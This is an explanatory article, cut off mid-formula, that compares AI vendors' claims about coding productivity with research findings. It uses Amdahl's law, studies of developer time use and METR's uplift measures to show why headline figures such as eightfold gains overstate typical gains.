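# AI Vendors' Productivity Claims and What Measurement Shows

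## What vendors claim and how productivity is measured

Generative AI tools produce text and computer code on request. The companies that sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and the start-up Cognition, advertise large productivity gains for professionals, especially programmers. Since the early 2020s, economists and software researchers have tried to measure those gains with experiments, surveys and records of programmers' work. Their results often differ widely from the advertised figures, partly because vendors and researchers measure different things.

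Four claims from the companies' own pages illustrate the range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of work inside the company that makes the Claude models, reports that its typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 "was merging 8× as much code per day" as in 2024. Google's chief executive told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track to accelerate delivery by eight times". Workers surveyed for OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) credited ChatGPT with saving them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Cognition's *Acceleration without chaos*, the sales page for its coding agent Devin, guarantees large customers up to $10 million of "engineering value", which the company counts in hours using "an estimator built to undercount".

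Anthropic counted lines of code, Pichai gave a forecast, OpenAI asked people for their impressions, and Cognition estimates how long the same work would have taken by hand. None of these measures finished work per hour of labour.

### From request to release

Suppose that customers of an online bank ask for a way to download a year's payments as a spreadsheet. Someone at the bank first decides whether the request is worth doing. A developer then works out what the customers need (which accounts, which date format, how to handle joint accounts), reads the existing code and settles on a design before writing any code. While writing, the developer saves the work in commits, which are recorded changes to the code. When the commits add up to a working feature, the developer bundles them into a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review.

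Automated tests run on the pull request, and a colleague usually reads it in a step called code review. The reviewer may send it back several times. After approval, someone merges it into the main code. It may wait there for days or months until the bank puts out a release, a version that customers can use, and bug reports come in after that.

Developers can use AI in this process in several ways. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the developer types, an interactive agent edits code alongside the developer, and an autonomous agent works on a whole task alone and submits a pull request. Vendors mostly count code when it is written or merged, before it is released. Cognition, for instance, claims no credit for sessions whose pull requests never merged. This is stricter than counting every line an agent writes, but the bank's customers still can't use a merged change until it is released.

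### Speed, quantity and value

Productivity is output per unit of input. The input is usually an hour of labour, but for a company that pays for AI, the AI is a second input, which headline figures seldom include. Output is harder to measure, and people tend to switch between speed, quantity and value when they discuss it.

If the developer at the bank finishes the download feature in two days instead of four, speed on that feature has doubled. Quantity doubles only if the developer spends the two saved days building a second feature of the same size, rather than in meetings or untangling what the AI wrote. If few customers use the second feature, the value of the developer's work has risen by much less than its quantity. A tool can also add value without saving time, for example by preventing a costly failure. "Uplift", a common word for the factor by which AI raises what a worker produces,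 is therefore ambiguous unless the claim specifies speed, quantity or value.

### Five types of claim

The oldest type is time saved on a task. GitHub found that developers using its Copilot tool finished a set exercise 55.8% faster, and Anthropic estimated from chat transcripts that Claude cuts the time for a typical task by about 80%. Such figures compare the time one activity takes with and without AI. They would equal the gain in finished work only if that activity made up the entire job or the rest of the job sped up equally. The result would also have to be as good as before, the measured time would have to include checking and later repairs, and the worker would have to put the saved time to equally good use.

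Google also reports the share of its new code that AI writes. Pichai put it at 25% in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). This share is a poor guide to productivity because it does not show how much code is produced in total. If engineers write as many lines by hand as they did before AI, and AI supplies 75% of the whole, the company is producing 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 times as much code. If the total has not changed, engineers write a quarter as much by hand as they used to. The 75% figure is consistent with both cases and everything between them. It also leaves out the work that remains for engineers. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the code is "AI-generated & approved by engineers", and approving it takes time.

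Companies have reported similar shares of AI-written code for very different ways of working, which is another reason for caution about the number. GitHub (2023) advertised that Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, "generates up to 46% of all code". Three years later Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put the share written by coding agents at about 50%. She offered the figure as an answer about productivity and added, as Computer Weekly reported, that it "certainly helps our engineers do more and move faster". That may well be true, but the share of code written by agents is not evidence of it.

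The share of code attributed to AI also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase to Claude, while its leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. People did not type all of the rest of the merged code, which includes code that other software generated automatically and work by Claude that the company's tracking missed.

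The quantity of code is a better measure than the share written by AI, because it at least measures total output. The best-known example is Anthropic's eightfold figure, which the company itself calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Eight times the code is eight times the finished work only if the average line is as useful to users as it was before. It is less useful if the AI takes 300 lines to do what a person would have done in 100, if engineers now build things that were never worth building by hand, or if more of the code is stuck waiting for review.

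In an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, respondents reported saving 40 to 60 minutes on days they used AI. Taken at face value, that is between 8% and 12.5% of an eight-hour day. A worker who spent the saved time as productively as the rest of the day would produce 9% to 14% more on those days, which is a useful gain but far from eightfold. The estimate depends on respondents knowing how long the same work would have taken without the tool, which they did not observe. In the same survey, 73% of engineers reported faster code delivery, but that figure does not measure how much faster, so a 2% gain counts the same as a 200% gain.

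The last type, the customer case study, usually has the largest numbers. It compares the time a project took with AI to the time it would have taken without it. The comparison holds if someone recorded the old pace rather than recalling it later, the new hours include setting up the tool and checking its output, and the customer had meant to do the work anyway. Applying the figure to all of the customer's work also assumes that the project is typical of that work.

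Pichai's Chrome example is a similar claim about Google's own work. The eightfold figure comes from the claimed compression of "a two-year timeline into three months", or 24 months divided by 3. The two years are an estimate, since nobody did the work by hand. As of July 2026, the three months were still a planned duration.

### Where 4,500 developer-years came from

In August 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, had saved "the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years of work" in upgrading old applications to Java 17, a newer version of the programming language. In his post, which the software developer and blogger Willison reproduced, Jassy wrote that upgrading an application had typically taken 50 developer-days and now took a few hours.

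AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains the calculation behind the total in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*. The company counted the dependencies it had migrated, which are the outside pieces of software each application relies on. It then assumed that a developer would typically need "a day or more" to migrate each one by hand. That time is a rule of thumb, and if half a day is closer to the truth, the saving is 2,250 years.

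The figures are at least consistent with each other. Amazon put the number of applications at 30,000 on an earnings call, Digiday reported. At 250 working days a year, the published total of 4,500 years comes to about 1.1 million days, or 37 days per application, which fits AWS's remark that many applications have dozens of dependencies. Jassy's figure of 50 days per application would have given a higher total of 6,000 years.

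The claim is weaker on what Amazon would have done without AI. Jassy wrote that the company had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. If most of the saving fell in that period, doing the same work by hand would have occupied some 9,000 developers full time. Amazon seems unlikely to have assigned that many, and more plausibly would have spread the upgrades over years and skipped some. In that case, much of the 4,500 years is work that AI made quick enough to be worth doing, not time that developers got back for other things. AWS also doesn't mention deducting the hours its developers spent checking the automatically generated changes, about a fifth of which they altered before shipping, by Jassy's count.

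The $260 million a year in the title of AWS's post has a firmer basis. Java 17 runs faster, so the upgraded applications needed fewer machines, and AWS estimated the saving from the machines it removed. This figure measures value, but the saving comes from Java 17, whoever does the upgrade. The AI brought the saving forward.

### Where Nubank's eightfold gain came from

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, had more than 6 million lines of data-processing code in one block and wanted to split it into modules. It planned for over 1,000 engineers to move about 100,000 pieces, called data classes, in 18 months. It gave much of this work to Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent. Cognition's *How Nubank refactors millions of lines of code to improve engineering efficiency* reports the gain in engineering time as eightfold in its headline, twelvefold in its overview, and 8 to 12 times in its results section.

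Cognition says it calculated the figure by dividing the typical engineering hours for migrating a data class by the hours engineers spent instructing Devin and reviewing its work on the same task. The ratio is sensible and includes review time, which many such figures leave out. However, Cognition does not give a sample size or explain how the "typical" hours were determined. The ratio also appears to exclude the hours Nubank's staff spent collecting old migrations to train and test Devin.

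The same page claims cost savings of more than 20 times, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page. If engineers still spend a twelfth of the old hours on the work, their wages alone come to about a twelfth of the old wage bill, so the saving cannot exceed about twelvefold even if Devin is free. Cognition calculated its figure by comparing "the cost of running Devin versus the hourly cost of an engineer", which apparently leaves out the cost of the reviewing engineers.

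In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (2026), a German team leader who blogs as Thomas examines both stories and two claims from banks. Morgan Stanley says it saved 280,000 developer hours with a tool that turns old code into English descriptions but writes no new code, while Goldman Sachs only expects its throughput to triple. Thomas finds no traceable measurement behind any of the four claims and notes that Amazon developers publicly disputed Jassy's number. His finding is a little too harsh on Amazon and Nubank, since both published a method, but their calculations use assumed or unexplained baselines and readers cannot check them.

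Amazon, Nubank and the Chrome team were also doing the same kind of work: changing the form of existing code while keeping what it does. Several other results on Cognition's customer list are migrations too, including one that Cognition says was 16 times faster. AI is unusually well suited to such work because the old code shows what the new code must do, and the same change recurs thousands of times, so effort spent teaching the tool helps with each repetition. The bank's download button has neither advantage. An eightfold gain on migrations could therefore be real and still be a poor predictor of gains on a developer's other work.

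### Why studies are hard to compare

Independent researchers have not agreed on a measure either. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or something close to it. A marker is whatever a study uses to measure productivity, such as minutes per task, pull requests per week, or a developer's rating of their own output. A typical study used about five markers.

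Two studies that seem to measure the same thing may not. Researchers measured task completion time, the obvious choice for a common measure, in different ways. Some timed it directly, while others asked developers to rate it on a scale or coded it from interviews. They also looked at whole tasks or parts of tasks, in made-up exercises or real projects. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare such results only by direction (faster or slower) and not by size, so they did not try to calculate an average effect. Answers to some survey questions don't even show a direction. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

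Results also vary with the type of measure used. In the review, 27 papers explicitly studied productivity and together reported 167 results with a direction. About 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The gap was wider when the reviewers compared loosely described tendencies, of which 81% were positive, with statistically tested effects, of which 54% were. The reviewers call these comparisons exploratory because several results often came from one paper. Still, the pattern gives some reason to discount claims based on impressions.

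Three quarters of the 45 studies observed their participants only once. Such a study can measure how long a task takes, but it cannot track the code through review to release or show whether someone had to rewrite it six months later.

Early researchers measured productivity by counting lines of code. Many now prefer broader frameworks such as SPACE, which covers satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. SPACE describes a developer's working life more fully, but it doesn't produce a single number to compare with a vendor's claim.

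### What each kind of study can establish

Any claim about the effect of AI is a comparison with how the same people would have done the same work at the same time without it. Nobody can observe that, and study designs differ in what they use as a substitute.

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the tool, or which tasks people may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference larger than chance would produce was caused by the tool. The result applies to the people, tool version and outcome studied, so an experiment that counts pull requests does not measure the effect on releases.

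Companies often adopt a tool without randomly assigning who gets it. Researchers can then try difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If adopters went from 10 pull requests a month to 14, and the others from 10 to 12, the estimate is (14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 extra pull requests. This removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally, such as a holiday. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which fails if, say, teams adopt AI just as they start a big new project.

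Surveys can show who uses AI, what they use it for, and how they feel about it. Satisfaction is worth measuring, and asking people is the only way to measure it. But when respondents say how much time they saved, their answers depend on how long they believe the work would have taken without AI, which they didn't observe. A larger sample gives a more precise average of those beliefs but doesn't make them more accurate.

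The most common problem is the selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. Thomas writes that this usually happens when developers choose for themselves whether to use a tool. Those who are curious, fast or working on easy tasks adopt it first, and the tool then gets credit for differences it didn't cause. Vendors' case studies are also selective, since a company has little reason to publish one about a customer who saw no change.

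Selection bias can understate AI's benefits, even in a randomised experiment. The research organisation METR had developers propose their own tasks, then randomly assigned which ones they could do with AI. Thomas reports that between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks on which AI would have helped a great deal, because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. The tasks they did submit therefore tended to be ones where AI helped less.

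## Amdahl's law and the share of a job that is coding

A tool that triples a developer's coding speed does not triple the developer's output, because developers also do a lot of other work. Amdahl's law gives the speedup for the whole job based on how much faster AI makes an activity and what share of working time that activity took up before AI.

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disputed the view of some engineers that single computers were near their limits and that the way forward was to have many of them work on a problem at once. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to have to happen in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but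 was very unlikely to cut it to a third. If housekeeping were halved, a fifth of the original work would still have to run in sequence, so the machine could run at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the upper limit at five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, and the formula that now carries his name is a later summary of the argument.

### A ten-hour job

Suppose a job takes ten hours without AI, and the developer spends three of them writing code. If AI triples the speed of coding, the coding takes one hour, the other work still takes seven, and the whole job takes eight. The overall speedup is 10 / 8 = 1.25.

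The general formula follows in the same way. Let P be the coding share, S the task speedup, and the time for the whole job without AI one unit. With AI, the other work still takes 1 − P, and the coding takes P/S. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

If AI wrote the code instantly, P/S would be zero and the overall speedup would be 1 / (1 − P). For the ten-hour job, that is 10 / 7, or about 1.43. A better coding tool cannot exceed that limit unless it also shortens the other seven hours.

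| Coding share (P) | S = 1.5 | S = 3 | S = 10 | S unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 35% | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Once a tool is reasonably fast, the share of the job it speeds up (P) matters more than how much it speeds up that share (S). If coding is 20% of the job, going from a threefold to a tenfold speedup in coding raises the overall speedup only from 1.15 to 1.22. A tool that triples the speed of half the job gives a larger overall speedup (1.50) than one that speeds up 35% of the job tenfold (1.46).

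The formula also gives the P needed for a given overall speedup. For the whole job to go more than twice as fast, the work that AI doesn't speed up must have taken less than half of the original time, so P must be above 50%. An eightfold gain requires P above 87.5%. These minimums assume that AI makes the activity instant. If AI makes it ten times as fast, doubling the overall speed requires a P of about 56%, and an eightfold gain requires about 97%.

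Nubank's eightfold figure could meet this condition. Devin could do almost all the work in its migration, so P was probably close to 100%. An eightfold speedup across everything a company's developers do would mean that AI had sped up nearly all of their work, including meetings.

### Time saved and output gained

If AI cuts the time a job takes by 20%, a ten-hour job takes eight hours. The developer can then do 10 / 8 = 1.25 times as much work in the same time, or 25% more. The two percentages are close for small savings, but the gap widens as the saving grows. A 50% saving in time allows 100% more output, and an 80% saving allows 400% more.

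In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm explains the law with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, which makes that step 15 times faster, but the meal still takes 46 minutes instead of 60. That is 23% less time, or an overall speedup of 1.30.

Articles about AI coding often confuse time saved with speedup. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts writing code at about 20% of the job and concludes that instant, perfect code would give only a 20% speedup. That 20% is the time saved, and the speedup would be 25%. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, starts from a share of 25% to 35% and writes that a "100% speedup" of coding would improve the whole by 15% to 25%. The overall speedup would be 14% to 21% if he means that coding becomes twice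 as fast, or 33% to 54% if he means that it takes no time.

### How much of the job is coding?

People who apply the law to software usually put the coding share between 16% and 35%. These figures come from surveys and recordings that define coding differently, and some are not shares of working time.

The most useful breakdown of developers' time from before generative AI is in *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, which collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. According to a summary by the newsletter DX, the survey asked about the previous workday, which should be easier to remember than a typical month. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), gives the Microsoft results for a typical day. Coding took 17% of the day, bug fixing 14%, testing 8%, code review 5%, specifications 3% and documentation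 1%. (The 2021 paper's table gives 17% for coding, but its text gives 15%.) Meetings took 15% and email 10%, and the rest went to activities such as breaks, interruptions and helping colleagues.

With the same data, the limit depends heavily on which of these activities AI speeds up:

| Activities AI speeds up | P | Overall speedup at S = 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 1.13 | 1.20 |
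| Coding and bug fixing | 31% | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| The above and testing | 39% | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| The above and code review | 44% | 1.42 | 1.79 |
| The above, specifications and documentation | 48% | 1.47 | 1.92 |

In a Microsoft Research podcast (2019), Zimmermann, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, said engineers spent about half the day on development, broadly defined, but only 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one. Those minutes are 20% and 14% of an eight-hour day.

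The Microsoft pattern doesn't seem to be unique to Microsoft. Russo and colleagues asked 192 software professionals from many organisations, all working from home in April 2020, about the same categories. Coding took 18% of their time, bug fixing 10% and testing 11%.

All of these people were estimating their own time. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues instead installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies. It recorded the active program and window every ten seconds, for an average of 11 workdays per person. Coding came to 21%, which included reading and navigating code as well as editing it. Bug fixing had no separate category. The study's 0.4% for debugging covers only the use of a dedicated tool, the debugger, so time spent finding a bug by reading code counted as coding. Code review took 1.3%.

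Developers spent a further 11.4% of their time on work-related web browsing, which included looking up documentation and code snippets. They can now ask an AI tool for much of that. Counting all of this browsing as coding raises P to 32% and the limit from 1.27 to 1.48. The researchers also couldn't classify the 12% of the time when developers were connected to other computers, so the true coding share could be as high as 33% even without the browsing. The study had only 20 participants, so its exact numbers deserve little weight, but it does show that the low figures aren't just a product of bad memory.

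Newer surveys tend to find lower shares. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 about their previous five workdays. Coding new features took about 11% of their time and debugging another 9%, with separate categories for refactoring (tidying existing code) and writing tests. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that may have taken time away from features.

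Another problem with using Kumar and colleagues' 11% as P is that it may understate the gain from AI. P is the share of time spent coding *before* AI, and developers at Microsoft were already using AI tools by 2024. If a developer used to spend 20 of every 100 hours coding and AI doubled the speed of coding, the same work would now take 10 hours out of 90, which is also 11%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a low coding share measured today may partly reflect time that AI has already saved.

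Some vendors publish low figures for the share of time developers spend coding. AWS said in December 2024 that developers reported "just one hour per day" of actual coding (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*). That is an eighth of an eight-hour day, so faster coding could speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1.14. AWS has no reason to avoid such a figure, because it sells an AI agent for the other seven hours of work.

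Data from code editors point the same way, though they too depend on how coding is defined. Dubach cites a median from the analytics company Software.com of 52 minutes of coding a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. The company's *Global Code Time Report* estimates that developers spend another 41 minutes in their editors on reading code, reviewing pull requests and browsing documentation. Counting those minutes raises the share to about 19%.

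### The 16% and the 35%

The often-repeated 16% figure comes from a survey by the market research firm IDC. Danshyna (2025), in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, reproduced the question, which asked developers what percentage of their time in a typical month they spent on each of eight tasks. "Application development" took 16% of their time. The other seven were writing requirements and tests (14%), security (13%), setting up automated build and release processes (12%), monitoring applications (12%), deploying code (12%), monitoring infrastructure (11%) and user experience (10%).

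These shares add up to 100%, but the listed tasks don't include meetings, email, debugging or code review. Respondents had to leave such work out or count it under one of the listed tasks, so it is unclear whether the 16% includes debugging or is a share of the whole working week. The answers are also suspiciously even. Respondents who didn't know how they spent their time and divided it equally would have given each task 12.5%.

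Some later publications have treated IDC's figure as Atlassian's own. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) shows a week with 16% "writing code" and 84% "other things", and credits IDC in a note. Atlassian sells project management software, and the same document includes its own survey. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, then described Atlassian's 16% as independent support for IDC's. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) attributed the figure to Atlassian's own findings. Someone who read all of these might think that several surveys had produced the figure, when only IDC's had.

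In Atlassian's own survey, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. But if coding takes up 16% of a 40-hour week, that is only 6.4 hours, so even instant coding could not save that much. Atlassian suggests that much of the saving comes from other work. This could explain the difference, since respondents did report using AI for finding information, testing and documentation. They may also have overestimated their savings, or the 16% may be too low.

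The upper end of the range comes from the consulting firm Bain (2025), which estimated from surveys of teams that make online software that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the time from initial idea to product launch. This estimate differs from the others by including testing and, more importantly, by being a share of all the time that passes before launch. That presumably includes days when a feature waits for a decision or a release and nobody works on it. By Amdahl's law, faster coding and testing could therefore shorten the time to launch by a factor of at most 1.33 to 1.54. This limit does not apply to how much a developer can produce, since developers can work on something else while a feature waits.

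Much higher shares are also available. *Knowledge Activation* cites a survey by JetBrains, which makes code editors, in which developers spent more than 60% of their working time on coding in a broad sense that included debugging and refactoring. At 60% the limit is 2.5. At the other extreme, *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), a review of research on how people read code, describes a study that logged 740 programming sessions by 18 developers. They spent 70% of the time on understanding the program and only 5% on editing it. If AI replaced only the editing, those sessions would go just 1.05 times as fast. (These are shares of programming sessions, not of the workday.)

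A December 2025 poll by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that developers spent more time writing code than on any other single activity. This is consistent with the Microsoft and IDC results, in which coding takes only a sixth of the day, because when a day is divided among many activities, even the largest can take a small share.

For an autocomplete tool that mainly helps with typing, a P of 10% to 20% seems about right, which gives a limit of 1.11 to 1.25. For an agent that also finds bugs and writes tests, roughly 30% to 40% is more reasonable. P also varies greatly between teams. An undated Atlassian article on Amdahl's law suggests that individual work, which includes drafting specifications, may take about half of the time in a small start-up and a tenth in a heavily regulated company. These shares are illustrative, not measured, but they would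 put the limits at 2 and 1.11, so a single industry-wide value of P would not fit both.

### When faster coding makes other work slower

In the calculations so far, the work that AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before, but it could take longer. Suppose the ten-hour job has three hours of coding and 1.5 hours of review. If AI triples the speed of coding, the job takes eight hours and the overall speedup is 1.25. If the AI's code is also longer or harder to follow, and review takes 50% longer, that adds 0.75 hours. The job then takes 8.75 hours and the speedup falls to 1.14.

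In general, if review takes a share R of the original time and grows by a proportion g, the formula becomes:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S + gR)

AI saves two hours of coding in this example, so the gain disappears if review takes two hours longer, which is about 2.3 times its original length. Beyond that point, the job takes longer with AI than without it. Only an increase in review time *per feature* counts. If the team builds twice as many features and spends twice as long reviewing them, the review time per feature is unchanged and g is zero.

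A review share of 15% is high compared with the 1% to 5% found in the time-use studies. With the Microsoft shares (17% coding, 5% review) and a threefold task speedup, a 50% increase in review time lowers the overall speedup only from 1.13 to 1.10. Additional bugs could reduce it more, because bug fixing took 14% of the time. If bug-fixing time also grew by half, the overall speedup would fall to 1.02.

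The formula includes hours of work, including the reviewer's, but not time spent waiting. Atlassian's article describes an imaginary engineer, Maya, who uses AI to finish the code for three features in one day. None of them reaches customers, because her reviewer, Tom, is in meetings and already has a pile of other requests. If Tom is the only person who can review and he has no time to spare, Maya's faster coding does not increase the number of releases. Amdahl's law would predict some increase, because using it to predict output assumes that people can spend the hours saved on coding wherever the team needs them. Maya could avoid part of the problem by reviewing someone else's code before starting on her third feature. Finding out how long reviews take in practice requires company records.

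### When the limit moves

The law compares two ways of doing the same job, so it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that Amdahl had assumed a problem of fixed size, and that on larger problems the part that must run in sequence can become negligible. Similarly, if code becomes quicker to write, developers might take on projects that need more of it, which would change the mix of tasks used in the calculation.

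The formula also assumes that tasks never overlap, since it adds up their separate times. That was reasonable for a developer using an autocomplete tool, but an autonomous agent can work while its user does something else. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the step-by-step order of development is disappearing as people spend less time writing code and more time managing what AI produces.

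Suppose an agent needs five hours for the coding in the ten-hour job, which the developer could do in three. If the agent needs no supervision and the developer can do the other seven hours of work in the meantime, the job takes seven hours instead of ten, a speedup of 1.43. An instant tool couldn't exceed that speedup, and neither could several agents running at once, as long as the remaining seven hours need the developer's full attention. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of that work has to wait for the code and agents do need supervision.

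The most serious objection to the low limits is that AI now helps with the rest of the job. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* argues for using AI to plan, coordinate, review and operate software as well as to write it. ITPro reported Bain's view that AI assistants could perhaps handle 40% of what developers do, including bug fixes, maintenance and review as well as new code. Companies that sell such tools have an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is correct. When an agent also runs the tests and fixes what fails, P should include the share of time spent on that work as well as on writing code.

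With several activities, each has its own share and its own speedup:

Overall speedup = 1 / (P₁/S₁ + P₂/S₂ + …)

The shares add up to 1, and S is 1 for anything AI leaves unchanged. With the Microsoft shares, if AI triples the speed of coding and bug fixing (31% of the time) and makes testing, review, specifications and documentation (17%) one and a half times as fast, the overall speedup is 1.36, compared with 1.13 if AI helps only with coding. Each S has to include the time people spend checking the AI's work, so a test suite that an agent writes in a minute and a developer checks for an hour counts as 61 minutes.

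Even if all of this development work took no time, the meetings, email and other activities that fill the remaining 52% of the day would limit the overall speedup to 1.92 times. For an eightfold gain, the time spent on those activities would also have to shrink by about three quarters. This is possible, since a team that needs fewer people to build something may also need fewer meetings. Amdahl conceded that computer engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but said it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

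## How the limit changes when workers shift their time

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but people tend to do more of whatever becomes quicker to do. Some developers told METR (2026) that they attempted different types of tasks once they had AI agents, favouring those the agents were good at. Such a shift can make the true gain larger than Amdahl's law predicts, but it can also make the gain look much larger than it is.

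### Four documents and four pull requests

METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not change the time for a document. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

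There are three ways to measure this engineer's uplift:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster the engineer could do the old day's work. Four documents and four pull requests took eight hours and would now take six, so the uplift is 8 / 6 = 1.33, or 33%. This is Amdahl's law with P = 50% and S = 2.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much longer the new day's work would have taken without AI. Four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours and now take eight, so the uplift is 12 / 8 = 1.5, or 50%.
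- **Uplift in value** is how much more the new day's work is worth. This depends on how useful four extra pull requests are without any extra documents. METR supposes that the value is the square root of documents times pull requests. It then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or 41%.

Many vendors' figures, such as Cognition's "engineering value", are closest to uplift on new tasks.

### Why the gain in value lies in between

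With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done 33% more of both, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests a day. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead. If that was the better choice, the gain in value must be at least 33%.

The upper limit comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. The new mix would have taken 12 hours then, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. The engineer chose to do four of each instead, so the old day's work was worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's. The new day's work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old day's.

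Economists have long used the same reasoning to measure the cost of living. When prices change, shoppers change what they buy, so last year's shopping basket and this year's give different measures of how much prices changed. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true effect on shoppers lies between the two.

According to *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the proof requires that the worker choose the most valuable mix of tasks that fits into the day, and that doing 10% more of everything be worth 10% more. METR adds that the worker needs accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task.

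Real workers may not meet these conditions. A company that rewards merged pull requests may get more of them than it needs, and people also spend time on AI tools to learn how to use them. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and writes six documents and four pull requests. That work would have taken ten hours without AI and takes eight with it, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. Under METR's value formula, value rises by 22%, less than either uplift. The usual order is still a reasonable starting point, but it is least reliable where people misjudge what AI does for them.

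### Cadillac tasks

The measures differ more as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour. The uplift is 67% measured on old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on new tasks. Someone who wanted an impressive figure could use the last one and truthfully report that the engineer's day of work would have taken three times as long without AI.

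The gap is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which someone would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now does in large quantities because AI has made them quick. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches gets a nicer car, but hasn't become richer by the old difference in price.

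One of the two economists began building apps for his own use once a Claude model could produce a working one from a single request. Software that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools made it easier, so the apps can't have been worth much effort to him. He and his co-author call the change in value modest.

A few tasks like this can account for most of a productivity figure. Suppose a developer at the bank spends seven hours on normal work and one hour having an agent build an internal dashboard. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken 40 hours. The day's output would have taken 47 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 47 / 8 = 5.9. If the dashboard is worth as much to the bank as two hours of the developer's normal work, the uplift in value is 9 / 8 = 1.13.

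The dashboard could also be worth much more than that. The bank's earlier decision not to build it shows only that it was worth less than 40 hours of other work. If it was worth 30 hours, the uplift in value would be 4.6. Time saved on new tasks is therefore an upper limit on the gain, but it doesn't show that there was no gain. The research group Epoch AI treats its estimates from engineers' code as upper limits because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, partly because extra low-priority tasks can inflate answers about speed.

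Amazon's 4,500 developer-years probably include many Cadillac tasks, since the company might never have done some of the Java upgrades by hand.

### A formula for shifting time

The gain in value depends on how easily more code can make up for less other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, the worker produces about σ% more code relative to other work.

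At σ = 0, the worker keeps code and other work in fixed proportions, as when every feature needs the same amount of code and the same amount of review. At σ = 1, the worker writes just enough extra code to use up the time saved by coding faster, so coding takes the same share of the day as before. Coding takes more of the day when σ is above 1, and less when σ is below 1 because the worker needs the time for other work.

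Cunningham derives the overall uplift for a worker who divides the day between two activities to get the most value. Suppose C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work and *a* is the weight given to code:

Value = [a·C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

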